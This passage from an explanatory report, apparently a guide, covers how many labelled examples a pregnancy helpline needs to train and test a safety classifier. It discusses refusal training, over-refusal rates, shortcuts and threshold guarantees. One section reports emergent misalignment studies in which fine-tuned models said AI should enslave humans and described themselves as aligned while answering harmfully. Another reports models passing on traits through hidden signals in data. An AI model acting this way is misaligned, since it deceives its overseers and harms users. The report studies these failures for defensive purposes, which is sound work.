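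WildJailbreak is a fairer comparison than TRIDENT because it also mixes harmful and harmless prompts. The result depends heavily on FalseReject, a test of over-refusal whose method inspired how Li and colleagues generated their own harmless prompts. LLaMA refused 11% of FalseReject's prompts after training on Less is Safer, compared with 49% after training on all of WildJailbreak. But on XSTest, which people wrote by hand, it refused 35% after Less is Safer and 6% after WildJailbreak. Without FalseReject, WildJailbreak would have the higher F1 on LLaMA, at 0.82 against 0.79, while Less is Safer would keep a small lead on Qwen. It is still impressive that Less is Safer comes this close with 2,400 examples, when WildJailbreak has 262,000.

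### How many refusals are enough

Before settling on 2,400 examples, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA on different numbers of harmful prompts, with no harmless ones:

| Harmful prompts in training | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
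| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Each version of the model was tested on 2,000 harmful prompts. Doubling the training set from 600 to 1,200 examples eliminated 38 unsafe answers, while another 600 examples eliminated only three more. Adding 1,200 harmless prompts to the 1,200 harmful ones cut refusals from 12.0% to 1.4% and raised unsafe answers only to 1.10%.

The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so these figures overstate how well the model would handle other prompts. On the outside benchmarks, LLaMA trained on the final dataset still had rates of 4.4% for unsafe answers and 28% for refusals. The levelling off at about 1,200 examples therefore shows how many LLaMA needed to learn what this dataset could teach it, and other kinds of prompts might have required more.

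### Choosing what the model gets wrong

The most useful safety examples to add may depend on the model. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mixed safety examples into the training of assistants for other tasks. They divided harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so only the prompts differed. In all three models they tested, attacks succeeded less often after training on the prompts the model had answered unsafely than after training on those it already refused. They then ranked examples by how much stronger the refusal in the example was than the model's own response, as measured from the model's internal activity. When safety examples made up an extra 1% of the data, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 13.7% of the time with examples chosen this way and 59.2% with random examples.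 Attack success rates don't measure over-refusal, so the model could also have refused more harmless requests.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a related idea for models that reason before they answer. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer. The researchers trained two models on the 700 examples, out of 40,000, that showed the largest drop.

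| | Before training | All 40,000 examples | 700 selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, 8-billion-parameter model | 32.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| JailbreakBench, 7-billion-parameter model | 31.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| WildJailbreak, 8-billion-parameter model | 19.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| WildJailbreak, 7-billion-parameter model | 38.0% | 1.0% | 6.0% |

The figures are again the share of attacks that succeeded. Training on 700 examples brought most of the improvement but left two to six times as many harmful answers as training on the full set, though Yin and colleagues call the two results comparable. The main comparison has no run with 700 random examples, so it doesn't show how much the selection contributed. It also doesn't test whether the selection increased over-refusal.

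Other savings are more modest. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used preference training, where each example pairs a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt and training makes the safe one more likely relative to the other. They ordered the examples by difficulty, starting with those where the model's own answer already resembled the safe one. With 75% of the examples, this method matched or beat ordinary training on the full set for both models tested. With 50%, it still did better on LLaMA but worse on Qwen. On a dataset four times larger, 50% was enough for both. Even these reduced sets contained thousands of examples.

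Kumar and colleagues also found that the labels in two widely used datasets were often unreliable guides to whether an answer was safe. GPT-4o-mini classified 82% of the preferred answers in one as unsafe and 87% of the rejected answers in the other as safe. In the first dataset, the preferred answer was the safer of two, but it could still be harmful. In the second, annotators had often rejected an answer because it was less helpful. After the researchers removed such cases, about 11,000 of nearly 93,000 examples remained. A helpline could make the same mistake if it asked its clinicians which of two replies is better and then treated the preferred one as acceptable.

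### Training from a written instruction

Fu and colleagues needed no written answers. Their method, a form of self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, receives each prompt with an added instruction, which is to refuse if the prompt is labelled harmful and to help if it is labelled harmless. The other copy, the student, receives only the prompt and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's prediction for each token of that answer towards the teacher's, so the student gradually learns to behave as though it had the instruction.

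The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers. The method had a better combined score for safety and over-refusal than this baseline at every size from 10% to 100% of the training set, on both models tested. It also did better in 46 of 48 comparisons in which the training set contained between 8 and 128 harmful prompts. These results show that the method makes better use of a small dataset, but they don't show that 8 harmful prompts are enough to make a model safe.

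In another experiment, Fu and colleagues found that training on 96 harmful prompts could work nearly as well as using the full training set, depending on the instruction. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on these prompts and between 96 and 960 harmless ones. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 83% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Training with the strictest of three instructions reduced this to about 5%, close to the 4.4% reached with the full training set. Training with a mild instruction reduced it only to 73%. Before training, the strict instruction had changed 78% of the model's answers from unsafe to safe, compared with 11% for the mild one.

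The 96 prompts therefore did little without an instruction that the model could already follow. The model also refused more harmless prompts after training on them than after training on the full set, about 24% instead of 8% in one test. The researchers picked the best version of each model by its test scores, which probably makes all the small-data results look slightly too good.

### Known norms and new ones

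The experiments in which a few hundred examples taught an assistant to refuse all concerned harms discussed extensively in language models' training data, such as crime, weapons and hate speech. Several also contain signs that the models had already learned the norm. The results therefore don't show that a few hundred examples can teach a model the norms of a new community.

Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained without safety examples disagreed when asked whether violence against women is a migrants' issue, but such models complied when told to write a reason why it is. The reasoning models that Yin and colleagues studied detected harmful requests internally but still answered them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety at One Shot* that a single example could bring refusals back to their earlier level, or slightly above it, in models that had previously learned to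 refuse harmful requests. One example can't describe the hundreds of other things a model should refuse, so the knowledge of what to refuse must already have been in the model.

Kumar and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of their training prompts, yet the trained models gave harmful answers to 3.8% of test prompts on those subjects. A model that classifies malware as harmful can generalize from refusing other harmful requests to refusing requests about malware. There is no comparable reason for this training to generalize to requests the model classifies as harmless.

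The helpline's norms are different because a chatbot probably knows what it means to guess a baby's sex, even if it doesn't usually refuse to. A few examples might be enough to teach it to refuse, provided they come with ordinary pregnancy questions that it should still answer.

The dangerous local remedy is a harder case. Fine-tuning can add facts as well as change behaviour, so twenty examples in different wordings could teach the chatbot to warn women about that remedy, but it would not learn about a second dangerous remedy that none of the examples mentions. As with the list of 40 foods, each arbitrary fact needs its own label or line in the policy.

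Before training anything, the helpline can get some idea of which situation it is in by putting a rule in the chatbot's prompt and testing it on a few dozen messages the clinicians have already labelled. The rule should let the model judge each message, unlike Fu and colleagues' strict instruction, which told the teacher that the prompt was harmful. If the chatbot applies "Do not guess the baby's sex" correctly to new wordings, it already has the concept, and a small training set has a good chance of making the behaviour permanent. If it is told "Warn women about dangerous remedies" and still recommends the local remedy, it lacks the fact that this remedy is dangerous.

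None of these studies directly tested how many examples a new norm needs. To do so, researchers would choose several norms that a model doesn't follow by default, some based on concepts it already has and others on local facts it lacks. They would train it on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of each, then test it on cases that share no facts with the training set and on acceptable cases that look similar. In the meantime, the helpline would do better to keep its list of dangerous remedies in the chatbot's prompt or the guard model's policy, where a clinician can easily add to it.

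## How a small set of labels misleads

A classifier can match nearly all the clinicians' labels, including some that the helpline held back from training, and still misjudge many real messages. This can happen because the labelled cases are unrepresentative by chance, which a larger set drawn in the same way will correct. But if the problem is how the helpline collected its cases, a larger set will have the same problem, and the helpline needs different cases instead.

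### A lucky draw

Suppose the helpline writes 20 versions of its policy prompt and tests each on the same 50 labelled messages. In the long run, every version would be right on 80% of messages. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will still score about 90% on average, and the helpline will adopt that version even though it is no better than the others. Similar prompts tend to make similar errors, which reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it.

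Scores can also change when the labels and the model stay the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes running one safety benchmark five times on the same model, with the usual randomness in its word choice. The results varied enough that a lucky run could have changed a researcher's conclusion, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning. If a language model judges the answers, the wording of its instructions also affects the scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), giving the same judge different instructions shifted scores by 24 percentage points and reordered the models in the middle of the ranking.

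Repeating the test, or retraining on a different random half of the labels, will show how much of a result is luck. More labels reduce the random error in a score, but halving it takes four times as many. For the 20 prompts, it takes fewer labels to test the top-scoring prompt on messages that weren't used to choose it, where its score should fall back to about 80%.

### When several rules fit

The labels may also fit several rules, in which case chance decides which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models can behave very differently on data from elsewhere.

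The researchers trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as a model's starting weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also tested them on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. The table shows how often two models of the same type disagreed.

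| | All ImageNet test images | ImageNet images of objects also in ObjectNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 16% | 25% | 51% |
| BiT | 6% | 9% | 25% |

The 51% disagreement rate overstates how often the seed determined whether an answer was right, because two models can disagree by giving different wrong answers, and the smaller models were right on only 26% of ObjectNet images. Better pretraining at least halved the disagreement, but BiT models trained with different seeds still disagreed far more on the new kind of image.

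Safety classifiers have the same problem. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model 40 times with different seeds to detect toxic text, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published one. At least one version disagreed with the others on roughly 30% of statements, though two versions picked at random would disagree on at most about 15%. On one dataset, the share with any disagreement was 38% for statements about race but only 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones. The versions disagreed even on some statements where the human raters were unanimous, so borderline statements were not the only cause.

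Those models were small by current standards, but large models with equal scores can also give different answers. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pairs of language models that each scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, disagreed on between 16% and 38% of the questions.

The helpline can check for this without any new labels. It trains five versions of its classifier on the same labels with different seeds and runs them on 10,000 unlabelled messages. When one version flags a message and another doesn't, exactly one of them is wrong. If two versions disagree on a share D of messages, their error rates add up to at least D, so their average error rate is at least D/2. Disagreement on 4% of messages would mean an average error rate of at least 2%, twice that of a classifier that never flags anything.

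Because emergencies are rare, the versions can agree on most messages and still disagree often about emergencies, as human judges can. The helpline should therefore also look separately at the messages that at least one version flags.

A penalised logistic regression on a frozen model, trained to completion, reaches the same weights whatever the seed. Several rules may still fit the labels, but the penalty selects the same one each time, so changing the seed won't reveal the others. The helpline can instead train each version with a different tenth of the labels left out, or with a different embedding model.

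More labels help if they cover cases on which versions of the classifier disagree. Agreement between versions is much weaker evidence that the classifier is right, since they may all have learned the same wrong rule.

### Shortcuts

A small labelled set can mislead through a shortcut, an accidental feature that separates the two classes in that set but doesn't reflect the policy in general. Mazza and Levi found one when they built their test of AI agents' plans. The 112 plans they started with were supposed to represent all the ways of breaking the instructions, but every one had the same fault, a missing tag at the end. The labels were correct, since the instructions required the tag, but a classifier that checked only for the tag would have caught all 112 and missed every other kind of bad plan.

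To repair the set, they put the tag back in all 112 plans. They used 30 as samples for generating training data and kept the other 82 as good plans for the test. An annotator then created 82 bad plans by adding different faults to the good ones. Good and bad plans now had the same accidental features, so only the faults could distinguish them.

Comparing models trained from different random seeds would not have revealed the missing tag. D'Amour and colleagues point out that when a shortcut works on the training data, models trained the same way should all have the same defect. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. More photographs from the same clinics would have had the same problem, because they too would have contained ink marks.

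Some shortcuts arise by chance, and more labels remove them. Suppose messages have 1,000 irrelevant features, each present in a random half of the messages. With 10 labels, the chance that a given feature matches the labels perfectly, or is their exact opposite, is 2 × 0.5^10, or about 1 in 500, so about two of the 1,000 features would separate the classes. With 20 labels, the expected number falls to 0.002. But if all the helpline's emergencies came from clinic records that start with a patient number, even 10,000 labels collected the same way would leave that shortcut in place.

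A shortcut is likely when a crude classifier, such as one that uses only message length or single words, does almost as well as the real one. A more direct test is to change the suspicious feature and nothing else. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) applies this test to guard models that are supposed to classify an assistant's response, by attaching the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. If the verdict changes, the model is classifying the prompt instead of the response. The helpline could remove the patient numbers from its emergencies and add them to ordinary messages. If this changes the verdicts, the helpline should add the edited messages to its training data.

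### Kinds of message the labels never touch

A labelled set can be free of shortcuts and still omit a whole kind of case. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, using LLaVA-v1.5, an early model that could answer questions about images. They trained one copy on the text-only safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues and another on their own safety dataset, which had 2,000 images. Both training sets also included the same 5,000 ordinary examples. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests.

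| Safety examples | Text only | Harmful request about a harmless image | Harmful image | Request written inside an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 87% | 73% | 90% |
| Text | 0% | 85% | 57% | 87% |
| Images and text | 0% | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |

A text-only test would have shown no difference between the two trained copies. Two of the image tests came from the same sources as the image training data, which favors the second copy, but the test of requests written inside images came from a separate benchmark.

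Some gaps do less damage. In another experiment, Zong and colleagues trained the model on 500 images, none of them about privacy, and it still refused every harmful image about privacy in the test. The base model probably already had the concept of a privacy violation.

Image safety remained difficult for somewhat later models. Helbling and colleagues tested eight models on the image pairs they had made. None was more than 76% accurate, and GPT-4o caught only 39% of the violations. These models had been trained on far more varied data, so their errors may have come as much from poor perception as from missing examples.

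Text classifiers can also miss violations of rules they weren't trained on. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a clause to a safety policy that forbids an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Two of three guard models had not been trained on such a clause, and on one dataset their recall was about 12 points lower for it than for the rules they had been trained on. The third, whose training had covered the clause, caught 91% of these violations.

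A score on the labelled set can't reveal which kinds of message are missing, because it is calculated only from the messages in the set. To find the gaps, the helpline has to list how its messages vary, for instance by language, stage of pregnancy, type of emergency, and whether they are typed, spoken or photographed, and count the labels for each combination. Mazza and Levi automated something similar for their synthetic data by having a language model rate how relevant each test case was to each variation used to generate the training data. A case counted as covered if at least one rating was above 0.5. As they added variations, coverage rose, and so did accuracy, quickly at first and then more slowly.

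The helpline could run the same check on unlabelled messages and send its clinicians the ones that match nothing. If it has no labelled photographs, labelling a few dozen would be more useful than labelling another thousand typed messages.

### A broader lesson than intended

A model can learn more from its examples than its trainers intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, all answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with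 none before fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers. The original 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that means harm", but a harmless reason for the request makes the second rule much less plausible.

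Pretraining seems to make the broad rule easy to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect of four unrelated kinds of narrow training data to one shared pattern of internal activity that was already present before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. But why narrow data generalises so broadly is still an open question, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a new benchmark for these effects.

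Emergent misalignment also depends heavily on the training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause it, while training on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparent, almost immediate recovery from it after a few good examples was largely a shortcut based on response length. The quick recovery disappeared once the lengths were equal.

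All these experiments deliberately trained models on bad answers, so they are weak evidence about the effect of training on a few hundred well-meant ones. A milder form of the problem is over-refusal after safety training. The helpline's chatbot could learn to be curt about pregnancy in general if every example shows it refusing, in one short sentence, to guess a baby's sex.

To detect this, the helpline should compare the chatbot's answers before and after training on questions unrelated to the new rule. Asking the chatbot about itself is not enough, because Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that some models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. Some test questions should also resemble the training examples in form. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked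 for answers written as Python code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that after other training data is mixed in, the problem can disappear from general tests but still occur on prompts that resemble the training context.

More examples of the same kind would fit both the broad rule and the narrow one. The helpline needs examples that fit only the narrow rule, such as warm and complete answers to other pregnancy questions. It would also be sensible to include the reason for each refusal, which here is that the law bans prenatal sex tests, although none of these studies tested whether giving reasons helps with local norms.

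If a model wrote the examples, reading them may not reveal what they teach. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The helpline should therefore generate its synthetic cases with a model whose general behaviour it would accept in its own chatbot.

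### Labels that go stale

A label can be correct when a clinician gives it and wrong a year later. Suppose the clinicians decide that every report of light bleeding should now go to a nurse, but 15 of the helpline's old labels mark such reports as not needing a nurse. Adding 15 new labels would only leave the set evenly split. The helpline has to find the old ones and change or delete them, which is easy if it recorded the date of each label and the rule behind it. Otherwise, someone has to reread the whole set. Precedents in a prompt have the same problem, since an old decision could contradict the new policy written just above it.

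If the messages change but the norms don't, the old labels stay correct but cover less of the traffic. Software can sometimes detect this change without new labels. Sandoval and Topcu trained small classifiers to estimate, from a guard model's internal activity, how likely each verdict was to conflict with the operator's policy, and set an alarm to go off when probable errors became more common. They tested it by gradually adding a type of harm that the classifiers had not seen in training. The alarm caught all ten types they tried, but typically only once the new type made up 11.5% of the traffic, a share that a new kind of emergency on the helpline might never reach.

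Such an alarm can't reliably detect a change in norms. The small classifiers learned the policy from old labels, so if the policy changes but the messages don't, their estimates won't change either. People have to notice the change, for example when nurses start overruling the system's verdicts. The helpline could also have its clinicians judge 30 old cases again every few months without seeing the earlier verdicts. If 10% of the labels were out of date, the chance that the 30 cases would include none of them is about 4%. Some verdicts will change only because clinicians are inconsistent, so they should explain each change before the helpline rewrites a rule.

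### What a balanced set does to precision

Small labelled sets often contain equal numbers of violations and acceptable cases, which makes flags look far more reliable than they will be in real traffic. If p is the prevalence,

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On a half-and-half set, its precision is

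(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.45 / 0.475 ≈ 95%

At the helpline's prevalence of 1%, it is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

The classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate in both settings, but the helpline has 99 acceptable messages for every emergency. If 10% of messages were emergencies, precision would be 67%, and if 0.1% were, it would be under 2%.

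Mazza and Levi's test of plans is balanced in this way, and their best model was right on 93% of the human-curated cases. If its errors were spread evenly over good and bad plans, its false positive rate would be 7%. If only one plan in 100 were faulty, about 12% of the model's flags would be correct. Faulty plans may be much more common than that, but an operator would have to find out how common they are before relying on the flags.

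Enlarging a balanced set would only make the misleading 95% figure more exact. The helpline can put its real prevalence of violations into the formula, provided the false positive rate measured on the set also applies to real traffic. It may not, because the acceptable cases in a small set are often chosen to resemble violations. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of those cases but only 0.5% of acceptable messages overall, its precision at the helpline would be about 65% rather than the 15% calculated above.

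The helpline can quickly check a classifier by counting its flags on unlabelled messages. The classifier with a 5% false positive rate would flag 5.85% of them. Since only 1% of messages are emergencies, at most 17% of those flags could be correct, even if the classifier caught every emergency. To make half of its flags correct with the same recall, the helpline would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.9%. On a balanced set of 500 cases, the classifier would raise about 12 false alarms at the higher rate and two at the lower, and two are too few to measure the lower rate accurately. To measure it, the helpline needs labels on ordinary messages, most of which will be acceptable.

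## Testing the boundary and correcting it after launch

The helpline has plenty of ordinary messages for measuring false alarms, but it needs examples of emergencies to measure how often the guard model misses them. If the model catches all n violations in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, by the same calculation as the 3/p rule for finding a first violation.

It therefore takes 59 violations without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. If the model misses one violation, the required numbers rise to 93 and 473. A good model can also fail by bad luck, since one that misses only 1% of violations has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59.

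If 1% of messages are emergencies, the clinicians would have to label about 30,000 random messages to collect 299 emergencies, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each. A typical random sample of 500 messages would contain five emergencies, and a model that caught all five could still miss up to 45% of emergencies.

Specifying the same boundary can take far fewer labels than testing it. Two labels are enough to teach a temperature threshold, and a clear policy may need none. But the number of violations a test needs depends only on the miss rate the helpline wants to rule out and how sure it wants to be, so a better policy does not reduce it.

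### What 24 violations can show

ModerationBench, the set of Bluesky posts, shows how uncertain a recall estimate can be. Majumdar and colleagues judged 27 of their 1,000 random posts (2.7%) to be violations, though their recall figures correspond to 24. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a recall of 0.67 with the full policy. The 95% interval is 0.47 to 0.82 if it caught 16 of 24 violations, or 0.48 to 0.81 if it caught 18 of 27. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 340 violations, or around 13,000 random posts.

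GPT-5.6 Terra caught 14 of the 24 violations (a recall of 0.58), two fewer than Gemini. Both models judged the same posts, so only the violations that one caught and the other missed help show which has the higher recall. If there were five of these, there would be a 6% chance that one of two equally good models caught them all. With six, the chance would be 3%. A difference of two violations is therefore no reason to prefer Gemini, although Gemini also raised fewer false alarms. The difference between these models and Bluesky's own system, which caught three violations, is much clearer.

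Errors in the labels add to the uncertainty. The researchers initially had 31 disagreements about the random posts, more than the number of violations. If they had settled a few of these disagreements differently, every model's recall could have changed by several points.

The posts that resembled moderated ones included about 346 violations. Gemini's recall on them was 0.87, with a narrow interval of 0.83 to 0.90. However, this doesn't measure recall across all violations, because these posts were chosen for their similarity to violations Bluesky had already found.

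### Using fewer test labels without bias

A test needs fewer labels if more of them go to messages that are likely to be violations. To keep the result unbiased, each labelled message must count as 1/p messages, where p is the chance that it was selected. Suppose the clinicians label one in 32 of the messages that the guard model flags and one in 1,940 of the others. Each emergency they find then counts as 32 if the message was flagged and 1,940 if it was not.

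The model's scores determine only which messages people label. Poor scores make the estimate less precise, but they do not bias it as long as every message has some chance of selection.

This method is also useful for regulation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall, not literal accuracy. They warn that estimating recall from random posts could be extremely expensive, and their simulations show that sampling by classifier score makes it much cheaper.

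Dividing cases into groups before sampling them can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulated test that drew 60 cases from each of ten groups. The spread of the recall estimate was 0.014, compared with 0.034 under random sampling. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) also sampled likely errors more often within each group. Their classifier was wrong about 1% of the time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 100 labels, their method estimated this error rate about as precisely as labelling 900 randomly chosen cases would have.

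The gain was much smaller on datasets where errors were common, and a poor choice of scores could make testing less efficient. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without dividing the cases into groups was slightly less efficient than random sampling. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that the ideal way to choose test cases depends on well-calibrated probabilities, which many neural networks don't provide, especially for rare categories.

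### Why some labels must go to unlikely cases

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that violates its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each post a chance of selection proportional to

views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

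The score comes from existing safety models. A higher γ concentrates the sample on high-scoring posts, and the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring post a chance of being sampled. In production, with ν and γ both set to 1, samples in three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Raising γ to 2 narrowed it by a further 15%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. When γ is very high, violations with low scores hardly ever enter the sample, and any that do are weighted so heavily that they distort the estimate. Making the scores less informative widened the interval by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average.

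Pinterest has a language model label the samples, which makes large tests affordable but brings a new problem. Let r be the labelling model's recall and f its false positive rate. If the true prevalence is θ, the measured prevalence will be

measured = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

For the helpline, with θ = 1%, r = 90% and f = 1%, the measured prevalence would be 1.89%, almost double the true figure. If the helpline knows r and f, it can correct this:

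θ = (measured − f) / (r − f) = (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.01

But the correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the helpline believed f was 0.8%, the formula would give a prevalence of 1.22%. To measure f to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to label about 9,500 acceptable messages. A labelling model can therefore reduce the human labelling a test needs only if it raises very few false alarms or if clinicians check the cases it flags.

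### Keeping the test separate

The helpline should never test only on cases chosen the same way as its training cases, as Krause and Chang did. Test cases also lose their value once someone uses them to change the system. If the helpline rewrites a rule after reading three missed emergencies, it needs new emergency cases to test the new rule.

It may make sense to have two test sets. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" labelled by experts, which deliberately includes more rare content and difficult cases than real traffic. Pinterest uses this set to compare labellers and prompts, and expands it by using software to find posts unlike those already in it. Pinterest estimates prevalence from separate samples of what users saw.

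A golden set is good for finding the kinds of cases a new prompt gets wrong, but its error rates don't carry over to real traffic. If engineers repeatedly adjust prompts to do well on it, the scores will also be too high, so the final test needs fresh cases.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

So far, the test has measured the miss rate at the guard model's existing threshold. The helpline could instead decide on an acceptable miss rate and set the threshold to meet it.

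A threshold chosen to miss no more than 5% of a set of labelled violations can still miss more than 5% of new ones. In a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) generated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each that kept the more serious type of error within 5% in the sample. The true error rate was above 5% for about half of the resulting classifiers.

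Neyman–Pearson classification puts a limit on the more serious type of error and then makes the other type as rare as possible. The method of Tong and colleagues works with any classifier that produces scores. The helpline would set aside n emergencies that played no part in training, score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, k − 1 of these emergencies fall below it. The chance that the true miss rate is above the limit α is then at most

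Σ (n choose j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1

The helpline picks the highest k for which this chance stays within 5%, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. With a 5% limit on misses, it needs at least 59 emergencies, the same number as in the test without a miss. With 59, the threshold must be the lowest score. With 93, it can be the second lowest, and with 124, the third lowest.

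The guarantee can cause many false alarms. If one of the 59 emergencies is a garbled voice message with a very low score, the threshold has to drop to that score, and the guard model may flag a large share of traffic. On average, the true miss rate would be about 1.7%, well below the limit.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, needs fewer violations but gives a weaker guarantee. For missed emergencies, the rule is to choose the highest threshold for which

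(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next emergency as a miss. With a 5% limit, 19 emergencies are enough if the threshold is at or below their lowest score, since 1/20 is 5%. With 59 emergencies, the threshold may miss two, since 3/60 is also 5%.

This keeps the miss rate within 5% on average over all the sets of emergencies the helpline might have drawn, but the helpline has only one set. With the threshold at the lowest of 19 scores, the true miss rate has about a 38% chance of being above 5%. With a threshold that misses two of 59 emergencies, the chance is about 43%. An organisation that sets many thresholds might accept that, but a single helpline would probably prefer the Neyman–Pearson guarantee.

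### When the guarantee fails

Both methods assume that future violations resemble those used to set the threshold. Conformal risk control requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the old and new cases is equally likely. *CARE* (2026) uses the method to control errors in medical summaries, and assumes that the documents used to set its threshold and later documents are drawn independently from the same source. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate exchangeability and extends the method to such cases.

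The helpline could easily break this assumption by taking its 59 emergencies from messages that the guard model had flagged. All of them would have high scores, so the threshold would be too high to catch emergencies that the model scores lower. Emergencies from clinic records might be written more clearly than real messages. Even a fair sample can become outdated, for example if more women start sending voice messages.

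The guarantee also covers only the overall miss rate across all emergencies. If one type makes up 5% of emergencies, the guard model could miss every case of that type and still have an overall miss rate of 5%. A separate guarantee for that type would need another 59 examples of it.

If 1% of messages are emergencies, a random sample would need about 5,900 messages to include 59 emergencies. So a helpline with 500 labels can't get a 5% guarantee for its whole traffic by random sampling.

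### Dividing the 500 labels

The clinicians have already used 200 labels to settle the questions that the draft policy left open. A reasonable plan for the remaining 300 is to use 100 for rare types of emergency, contrast pairs and a few cases where the models agree, and keep 200 for the final test. Noora Health held back a larger share, more than half of its labelled queries.

Two hundred random messages would contain only about two emergencies, too few for a useful test. Instead, the helpline can run a second model, told to flag anything that might be urgent, and divide a month's messages into three groups. The table shows possible test results for the guard model in the earlier example, which catches 800 of 1,000 emergencies and raises 800 false alarms.

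| Group | Messages | Labelled | Emergencies found | Estimated emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the guard model | 1,600 | 50 | 25 | 800 |
| Flagged only by the second model | 1,400 | 100 | 7 | 98 |
| Flagged by neither | 97,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

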